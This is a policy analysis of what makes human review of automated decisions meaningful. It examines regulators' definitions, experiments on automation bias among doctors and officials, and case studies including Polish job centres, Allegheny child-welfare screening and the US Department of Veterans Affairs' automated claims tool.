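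The decision must also come early enough to prevent the harm. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber about €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* explains that Uber's systems had suspended the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken needless detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that computers had permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers with low customer ratings.

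Uber denies automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that its policies included human review. But a suspended driver loses fares even if someone later restores the account. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

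The same authority had applied this condition to public benefits two years earlier, when the Dutch government asked about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for closer checking. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that such selection needs no special legislation if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. This is sensible, but it depends on selection being harmless in itself. If an application selected for checking goes unpaid for four months, the selection has already done some harm by the time an official opens the file.

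Of the seven conditions, giving reasons is the weakest guarantee of a meaningful decision, though it is still worth requiring. A reason like "the March scan shows no loose fragment" applies only to Hale's request, whereas "not medically necessary" could accompany any refusal. To write the specific reason, a reviewer has to check the scan, and Hale's surgeon can respond by sending a newer one. However, a language model can produce an equally specific sentence in a second, and people are good at finding reasons for conclusions they have already reached.

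These conditions allow a reviewer to reach a different result from the software, but they do not make that likely. Experiments suggest that many reviewers defer to the software even when all the conditions are met.

### How regulators define it

Privacy regulators have written most of the definitions, because the laws they enforce treat a decision as fully automated unless a person's part in it is real. European data protection authorities adopted the most influential definition in 2018, in their guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR. Under those guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as fully automated. A 2019 post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, adds that reviewers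 must "weigh up" and "interpret" the recommendation.

The ICO's latest guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more detailed. It says the reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data behind it. She should do this in every case, because spot checks leave people whose cases aren't checked with no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

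The ICO found that many employers were failing to meet this requirement when they used software to sort job applicants. They thought the software was only supporting their decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who sees each candidate's score as red, amber or green. He is trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Staff in a benefits office could easily read the promising claims closely and the weak-looking ones hardly at all, when they need to do the opposite.

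One passage in the ICO's draft could create a loophole. Under it, software does not make a decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A company in Cigna's position could argue that its doctors had likewise decided in advance which diagnoses justified which tests. That argument would be weak, since whether a patient needs a test is a more individual question than whether a shop accepts a card. Still, the draft would be safer if it excluded medical and benefit decisions from this passage.

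The draft is not yet final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed in May 2026, that the ICO expected to publish a final version that summer, and that a statutory code would follow no earlier than 2027. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

California's privacy agency finished its own regulations in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Those rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations do not bind public agencies, so they would not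 cover Cole's claim.

| Condition | European guidelines (2018) | ICO draft (2026) | California (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes, in general terms | In how the system works | In interpreting and using the output |
| Access to the record | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
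| Enough time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Freedom from penalties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reasons specific to the case | Not mentioned | A record of the person's involvement, but not her reasons | Not mentioned |
| Decision before the outcome takes effect | Implied | Yes | Implied |

The Dutch authority's July 2025 guide is not in the table because it offers questions and examples instead of a definition. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) groups the questions and examples under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Under the guide, the reviewer should look beyond the facts that the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guide also covers the design of the reviewer's screen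 and when she takes part in the process.

The Dutch guide is also the only one of the four that directly addresses time. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the press release accompanying the guide, warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result. None of the guide's four headings is specifically about reasons or protecting reviewers who disagree, though an organisation could address both under governance.

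The European test does not mention time, but a company with PxDx's pace would still fail it, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds. The omission matters when a reviewer gets four minutes for a file that needs twenty. She has opened it, looked at the main documents and formed a view, and her employer can truthfully describe each of those steps to a regulator. New York's repealed definition also left out time.

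The omission of penalties for overriding the software is harder to excuse. A reviewer may have full formal power to override it, but also a manager who questions her each time she does. A regulator that asked only about her powers would not learn about the manager's questioning.

The ICO and California definitions also mainly require competence in the tool, whereas the American insurance laws require competence in medicine. A reviewer who understands how the software scores a knee operation could satisfy the privacy rules while knowing little about knees, and a skilled surgeon could satisfy an insurance law without knowing what the software leaves out. Neither would be well placed to catch the mistakes in Hale's case, so a drafter would do better to require both kinds of knowledge.

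These definitions can have a perverse effect, because meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules for automated ones. Under the UK rules, for example, the right to a human review afterwards applies only to fully automated decisions. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that the reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts, and should consider any new evidence. An employer or agency that can point to a human decision-maker does not have to offer such a review under the automated-decision rules, though other laws, such as those on benefit appeals, may require it. This gives it a reason to exaggerate its staff's involvement. A person whose refusal was only glanced at by staff may end up with fewer rights than someone refused by a fully automated system.

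### Blame without control

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 article, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when this person takes the blame, it protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

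One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Many early accounts blamed the operators. They had made serious mistakes, but the light did not show the valve's actual position. A rater who relies on a summary sheet with a reading missing is in a similar position.

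Elish argues that responsibility tends to stay with the nearest human after control has moved elsewhere, though she does not claim that people in automated systems are never at fault. In benefits and insurance, the reviewer may not suffer much, since applicants seldom learn the reviewer's name. But the reviewer's signature can still protect the organisation, because it lets managers describe an automated refusal as somebody's professional judgment. A law that requires a signature but none of the seven conditions would make it easier for managers to do this.

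The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of what "meaningful human control" consists of in 2018. They were responding largely to the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded such control without agreeing on what it meant. They propose two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge of it and to the relevant facts. Robodebt failed this condition because the debts it raised did not depend on what people actually earned while on benefit. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A doctor who signs batches of refusals from a system that no one has explained to her would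 not meet this condition, though a colleague who designed the system might.

On this account, a person in the loop is not enough for control and is not always necessary. A bored official who presses a button to confirm each result does not help meet either condition. VA's automated grants to survivors, however, could be under meaningful human control even though nobody reads each application, provided that the rules respond to the right facts and a responsible official understands them. The account usefully corrects the assumption that every decision needs its own signature, but the seven conditions still apply when a law guarantees an individual that a person will decide her case, because good control of the system as a whole does not meet that guarantee.

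Tracking also leaves open the difficult question of whose reasons the system should follow. An insurer's program might respond precisely to its managers' wish to spend less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that these are not the relevant moral reasons. But an insurer also has a legitimate reason to refuse treatments that do little good, since other members pay for them, and a patient like Hale has an equally legitimate reason to want his own knee looked at. The account does not settle how to weigh these two reasons.

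### Two reviewers and one denial

Suppose the file supporting Hale's request runs to 60 pages. On page 41, a physiotherapist notes that his knee catches on the stairs. The software's summary omits this note and recommends refusing the request. Two reviewers, Dr. Marsh and Dr. Patel, each receive the file. Both are knee surgeons trained in the software, and both may approve the operation if they disagree with the software's recommendation.

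Marsh spends 12 minutes on the file. She finds the physiotherapist's note, looks at the scan and sees no loose fragment. She concludes that the catching comes from the arthritis, which the operation is unlikely to relieve, and refuses the request. In her reasons, she cites both the note and the scan, and adds that a newer scan showing a fragment would change her view.

Patel's company expects him to complete 40 requests an hour, which gives him 90 seconds for each, or 1.5 seconds a page if he tried to read everything. If he departs from the recommendation, he must write a justification, which puts him further behind. He reads the summary, finds it sensible, and signs the refusal with a standard paragraph about medical necessity.

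Both refusals come before Hale's surgeon receives an answer, and both are probably correct. But if the scan had shown a loose fragment and the summary had missed it, Marsh would have approved the operation and Patel would have signed the same refusal. Patel has the competence and the formal authority to decide. He can open the full record but has no time to read it, he is penalized for disagreeing, and the reasons he gives are not about Hale.

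Patel's decision would probably not meet the European, UK and Californian definitions, because he did not consider the relevant data. His company could reply that the summary contained the relevant data, and an investigator would need to know about page 41 to prove otherwise. The case would be easier to bring under a definition that included the time spent on a decision, since the company's own quota would be the main evidence.

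If Hale had a loose fragment and came to harm because of the refusal, a medical board could discipline Patel, who signed it. Elish's idea fits him only partly, because he could have slowed down or complained, so he deserves some of the blame. But punishing him alone would leave his replacement with the same 90 seconds.

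## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss many others. In one experiment that planted errors, even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the affected images right. Reviewers also sometimes change correct results to wrong ones. Whether human review improves decisions depends on how often reviewers fix errors, how often they introduce them, and how accurate the software was.

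*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when a rater never looks for Dana Cole's missing blood pressure reading because her summary sheet shows no gap. In a commission error, a person follows the software's advice despite evidence against it, as when a rater sees the reading in Cole's records and still goes by the sheet. People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

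### How much a check can achieve

Suppose software recommends a result in 10,000 files and is wrong in 1,000 of them. Reviewers catch 30% of the errors, which corrects 300 files and leaves 700 wrong. They also wrongly change 3% of the 9,000 correct results, which adds 270 new errors. The agency ends up with 970 errors, only 30 fewer than without review. At ten minutes a file, the review takes about 1,667 hours, or roughly 56 hours for each net error removed.

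The table shows how many errors remain at other rates. Without any review there would be 1,000.

| Share of errors caught | 1% of correct results wrongly changed | 3% wrongly changed | 10% wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 1,170 | 1,800 |
| 30% | 790 | 970 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 490 | 670 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 190 | 370 | 1,000 |

If software gets 10% of files wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of those errors but also spoils 10% of the correct results leaves the total number of errors unchanged. In general, let *e* be the share of files the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. When *e* is 10%, *c* must be more than nine times *f*. When *e* is 2%, *c* must be more than 49 times *f*.

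The same reviewers who reduce errors when the software is often wrong can therefore add errors when it is more accurate. If the software were wrong in 200 of the 10,000 files, reviewers who caught 30% of its errors and wrongly changed 3% of its correct results would leave 434 errors, more than twice as many as the software made alone.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, does not show which of these is happening. In the original example, reviewers change 570 files, or 5.7%. The rate would be the same if they corrected 100 errors and made 470 new ones.

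Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. Suppose all 10,000 files were recommended refusals. The reviewers would then have given 300 people something they were entitled to and 270 people something they were not. If a wrongful refusal harms an applicant much more than a wrongful approval harms the programme, the review is worthwhile even though the total number of errors barely changes. Legislators who want a person to check refusals could therefore accept every number in the table and still defend their rule.

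### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine offers the clearest experiments, because researchers can choose cases with a known answer and plant wrong advice in some of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

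Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures allow a rough version of the earlier calculation. Anyone who copied the tool on the last 40 images would have made 12 errors. At the reported rates, a very experienced reader would have made between 11 and 12, a moderately experienced one about 14, and an inexperienced one about 15. So checking by the most experienced readers removed almost no errors on balance, and checking by the others added some. The comparison is harsh on the readers in one respect, because they were grading suspicion on a scale, and being one grade off may do a patient little harm. The review also warns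 against applying the figures to ordinary practice, since the tool was simulated and its error rate was high.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged about 73%, against about 85% for the other half, whose advice lacked these errors. These scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was presumably about twice as large.

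*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another randomized study, also reports signs of overreliance. Its software made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, which left little time to check them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made participants much less accurate than they were unaided. The review reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though this figure may refer to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less.

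Doctors may also fail to benefit from software that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a language model did not diagnose significantly better than those with only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. AI has improved a great deal since then, but doctors will not benefit from a better model if they ignore its correct answers.

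*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect by the usual conventions. This is a demanding comparison, and the combinations did beat people working without AI, so the finding gives an agency no reason to take the software away from its staff.

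Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The arithmetic above suggests this is because a person who is better at a task than the software can probably recognise many of its errors, while a person who is worse will often "correct" results that were right. This is awkward for legislators, because agencies usually say they are buying software that outperforms their staff.

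### Officials and biased advice

Few of these experiments involved people who decide claims for a living. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc came closer in three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants making a decision about teachers' jobs saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

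In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it does not show that people resist bad advice. A rater who trusts a faulty summary sheet no more than she trusts a colleague can still follow it and get the claim wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers found a different problem. People followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Reviewers like these would correct the software's errors for some applicants but not for others, so their average catch rate could be reasonable even if their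 rate for a minority was very poor.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement might fade as officials forget the scandal, but one experiment can't show whether it will. Civil servants may also be more careful than the public.

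In a larger test run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

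About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones, and they could override the fair AI to follow these preferences.

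The professionals agreed with the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Each choice was between two applicants, so choosing at random would have produced agreement half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, therefore described the professionals as having "largely ignored" the AI. Yet the biased recommendations still changed who got jobs and loans. A professional who followed the AI in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the other nine would agree with it about 55% of the time, and that would be enough to pass on some of its bias despite frequent disagreement.

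The experiment is an imperfect test of oversight because nobody asked the professionals to look for discrimination, and their pay depended on picking high performers. The generic AI was also somewhat more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own checks, so the professionals had a financial reason to prefer it. A benefits agency could give its reviewers clearer instructions, but they would also have an employer's interests to consider. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

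### Evidence from real offices

Poland's job centres were one of the clearest cases of human review in name only. From 2014, they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their personal details and interview answers. The profile determined what help people could get, and those in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reported reasons were lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

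The software is unlikely to have been right almost every time, since a few personal details and interview answers cannot capture everything that keeps someone out of work. But the low override rate alone does not prove that the clerks failed. Nobody compared the profiles with what happened to people afterwards, so the number of errors the clerks missed is unknown. The count may also leave out some changes, because a clerk who disliked a likely result could have suggested different answers during the interview, with no override recorded. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

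Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and the worker decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

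The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores did not fit the families described to them. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, acknowledges that the workers overrode many of the tool's errors.

A second study of the same office, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covered four years of decisions. If the tool alone had decided, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated would have been 20%. The workers reduced it to 9%. They said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the score could not measure. This is good evidence that people can reduce a tool's disparities, but a smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate, and the results on accuracy were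 mixed.

The most likely explanation for the difference between Poland and Allegheny is that the reviewers had different information. An Allegheny worker had heard the caller describe what was happening, which the score did not take into account, so she could check the score against the caller's description. A Polish clerk had met the applicant but had little time to learn more than the questions covered. If so, a reviewer who has only Robert Hale's file and a summary of it is in a position closer to the Polish clerk's. Her best chance of catching an error is to read something the software did not use, or to call the surgeon.

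Doctors reading electrical traces of the heart can also check the computer's diagnosis against the trace itself. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of traces that a computer had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and one in ten led to unnecessary drugs. That is a serious failure, but it implies they rejected about three-quarters of the errors, far more than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. Heart traces are short and familiar, and a doctor can check one in a minute or two.

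But more discretion does not always help. Green cites research on American judges who see a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again or fail to appear in court. The judges often detained people who were recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

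### Does a human check excuse bad software?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, all three assume, without evidence, that people can find and correct an algorithm's errors.

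Green's second, more original argument is that legislators who believe a person will catch the errors may allow software they would otherwise have rejected. The law then makes a flawed tool seem more trustworthy than it is. Green writes that oversight policies "provide a false sense of security in adopting algorithms."

Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's accuracy and bias, but was reassured by the judge's discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

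Oversight also lets an organisation describe its software in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" for staff when critics objected. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, though he had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that a human-oversight law can help set up Elish's moral crumple zone in advance.

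He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to write a report justifying the software, with evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the software without approval.

The justification would address how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. If a decision needs little discretion and the software has passed rigorous tests, Green would let agencies rely mostly on the software. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide without it unless tests show that it improves their decisions. Cole's blood pressure rating, which depends mostly on numbers, might suit a well-tested program. Hale's operation requires more judgment, so Medicare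 would have to show that reviewers decided such requests better with the software than without it.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, recommends relying on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine called for the act to require tests of human oversight. An agency could run such a test without much difficulty by giving 50 raters files with known answers, half with the software and half without, and comparing the results before buying the software.

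Green's first argument is somewhat too sweeping. Much of his evidence comes from laboratories and criminal courts, and the Allegheny workers show that trained staff with their own information can do better. He accepts that the upper limit of human oversight is "an open empirical question" and that better design may raise it. Even so, the evidence supports his view that legislators should not assume oversight works.

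A stronger reply to Green is that institutional oversight cannot find an error in one person's file. Tests might show that a program handles knee operations well on average, and an elected council might approve it, but only someone who looked at Hale's records could find the loose fragment in his scan. However, a reviewer working through files one at a time may never discover that the program drops every third blood pressure reading. Individual and institutional checks find different errors, so an agency that chose only one would miss many of them.

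Institutional review could become a formality too. Canada already lets departments score their own systems, and an agency that wants a program will usually find reasons for it. An elected body with hundreds of tools to approve may give each one little more attention than Cigna's doctors gave the claims they denied. Green's process would also take time, and he would have people decide without the software until it was complete. Veterans waiting for benefits might reasonably object to the wait if the software speeds up their claims. These problems don't justify a law that requires only a signature, but they suggest adding Green's tests to a human-decision rule instead of replacing the rule with them.

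### Which remedies have evidence?

The most promising change is to have reviewers reach a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, and his own with Yiling Chen, in which designs like this improved people's use of AI. These designs make people do thinking they would otherwise skip. In the Buçinca experiment, participants disliked the designs that most reduced their overreliance, so managers should expect complaints.

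Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation takes more time, because the reviewer has to read the file properly. It also guards only against mistakes in recommendations. Cole's rater could record a percentage first, but if she bases it on a summary that omits a reading, she will still make the same mistake. To prevent that, an agency would have to let her see the original records first, or at least a sample of them.

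Explanations of an algorithm's output help reviewers less than their popularity with regulators suggests. The studies Green reviews found that explanations did not help people use the output better and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same for more recent medical tools. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, participants received an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice, but still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's score, but the biased AI still influenced people.

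A fluent explanation from a language model could be even more persuasive, though research on this is at an early stage. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most studies have tested whether the models' diagnoses are right and neglected how the explanations affect doctors. These concerns don't justify withholding explanations from applicants, who can use them to find a missing fact.

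Making the output easier to check seems more useful than explaining it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. VA's tool links each line of a summary to the original record, which should therefore help a reviewer catch a misread number. The links cannot help her find a record that the software left out, because the summary has no line for it.

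Training helps a little. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of the older research, which Green cites, found that automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss. Expertise in the subject appears to help more, since the very experienced radiologists correctly read about twice as many of the wrongly labelled images as the beginners did. An agency that gives software-assisted reviews to its newest staff because it thinks the software makes the work easy is choosing the reviewers who appear least likely to catch the software's mistakes.

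The evidence for lowering caseloads is mostly indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and the Polish clerks reportedly blamed lack of time. A reviewer cannot check a 60-page file in 90 seconds, but it is much less clear how many more errors she would catch in 20 minutes than in ten. In the example of 10,000 files, if doubling the time raised the catch rate from 30% to 60% and left the rate of wrong changes at 3%, the number of errors would fall from 970 to 670. The extra 1,667 hours would remove 300 errors, at about five and a half hours per error, far fewer than in the first ten minutes. If the catch rate rose only to 33%, the same extra hours would remove just 30 errors.

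## How has the rule worked for veterans' disability claims?

No statute forbids VA to let software decide a disability claim, but VA's practice is to have an employee make each decision. The PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, also set out how Congress would like VA's automation to work. VA appears to have kept to its practice, in that a person issues every disability determination. Over the same years, however, reviewers have found far more mistakes in how VA gathers evidence. Software may have caused some of them, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how many.

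### From the claim to the rater

VA launched Automated Decision Support (ADS) as a trial in December 2021, then extended it to more medical conditions and eight regional offices. VA official Raymond Tellez told Congress in June 2023 that the tool worked by "determining eligibility, gathering evidence, and auto ordering exam when necessary", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *From Months to Hours* (2024). Offices across the country now use it, though only for certain conditions, according to a November 2026 investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, that KSL also published.

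In Dana Cole's claim, ADS would scan her VA and Navy records for keywords and data points and write the summary. If it classified the evidence as sufficient, it would pass the file to a rater. Otherwise, it would order a medical examination.

Deciding whether the file holds enough evidence has legal consequences. Federal law gives VA a "duty to assist" veterans in obtaining the evidence their claims need, including an exam where one is necessary. If a claim goes forward without a necessary exam, VA has made a duty-to-assist error. The rater can send the file back, but a rater who misses the error may deny the claim for lack of evidence that VA should have gathered.

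The tool could also order an unnecessary exam. According to the transcript of an April 2025 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, members were told that VA automatically denies a claim if the veteran misses a scheduled exam without good cause and does not reschedule, even if the file was already sufficient. If software had ordered the exam, the denial would follow from the software's order, and the person signing the denial would have little left to decide.

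### Who made 300,000 decisions?

VA told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported. But VA's budget documents attribute nearly 300,000 claim decisions in 2023 to its Automated Decision Support (ADS) system, according to KSL.

The budget figure probably counts decisions that ADS helped to prepare. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the tool sets ratings by itself. Still, VA used the larger claim when asking for money and the smaller one when lawmakers were worried, and a legislator who had seen only one of them would have a poor idea of how the agency works.

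By April 2026, ADS was handling about 50,000 decisions a month. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims between October 2025 and March 22, 2026, or roughly 250,000 a month. If the two figures count the same thing, ADS was involved in about one claim in five. VA plans to apply it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027. At the same volume, that would be about 225,000 a month, so a defect in ADS could affect more than four times as many veterans as it could now.

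### Five times as many errors

VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, the last before ADS, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Hogan (2026) reported this increase alongside the spread of ADS in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*. In higher-level reviews, where a more senior employee looks again at a decision the veteran disputes, the share of decisions sent back also rose over those years, from about 23% to 35%.

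VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, replied that there was "no evidence" that ADS was causing errors. He pointed out that the number of denials going to higher-level review had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. This is a good explanation for much of the increase in the count. VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more appeals will reveal more errors even if the work is no worse than before. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, which leaves about 65,000 errors to explain. (The calculation is rough, because Slaven's period starts a year earlier than the error count.)

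More appeals do not by themselves explain why reviewers sent back a larger share. If reviewers send back 230 decisions in 1,000 reviews, they should send back about 920 in 4,000 reviews of similar cases, which is still 23%. At 35%, they would send back 1,400. The Beam asked Slaven about the rising share, but Slaven did not address it.

A change in the kinds of cases under review could explain the rise. Suppose reviewers send back 15% of simple cases and 45% of complicated ones. If complicated cases made up 27% of reviews in 2021 and 67% in 2026, the overall share sent back would rise from 23% to 35% even if VA had become no worse at either kind. That is a very large shift, but the PACT Act did bring a surge of toxic-exposure claims. In *VA Disability Benefits*, his testimony as the GAO's chief scientist, Thomas (2026) noted that the act had also made VA's decisions more complicated. VA hired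 more claims staff to cope, and new staff probably make more mistakes. These changes all came while ADS was expanding.

VA also cites its accuracy rate. Margarita Devlin, the senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy over the previous 12 months was 93.95%, the highest in two years though below VA's target of 96%. The rate comes from a sample of claims that includes approvals as well as denials, and it scores each medical condition separately. If a veteran claims five conditions and each has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 73%. (The real figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same files.)

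This accuracy rate is consistent with reviewers sending back 35% of the decisions they see, because veterans are more likely to dispute decisions that look wrong. It also doesn't show whether the work has gotten worse since 2021, because a two-year high may still be lower than the rate before ADS.

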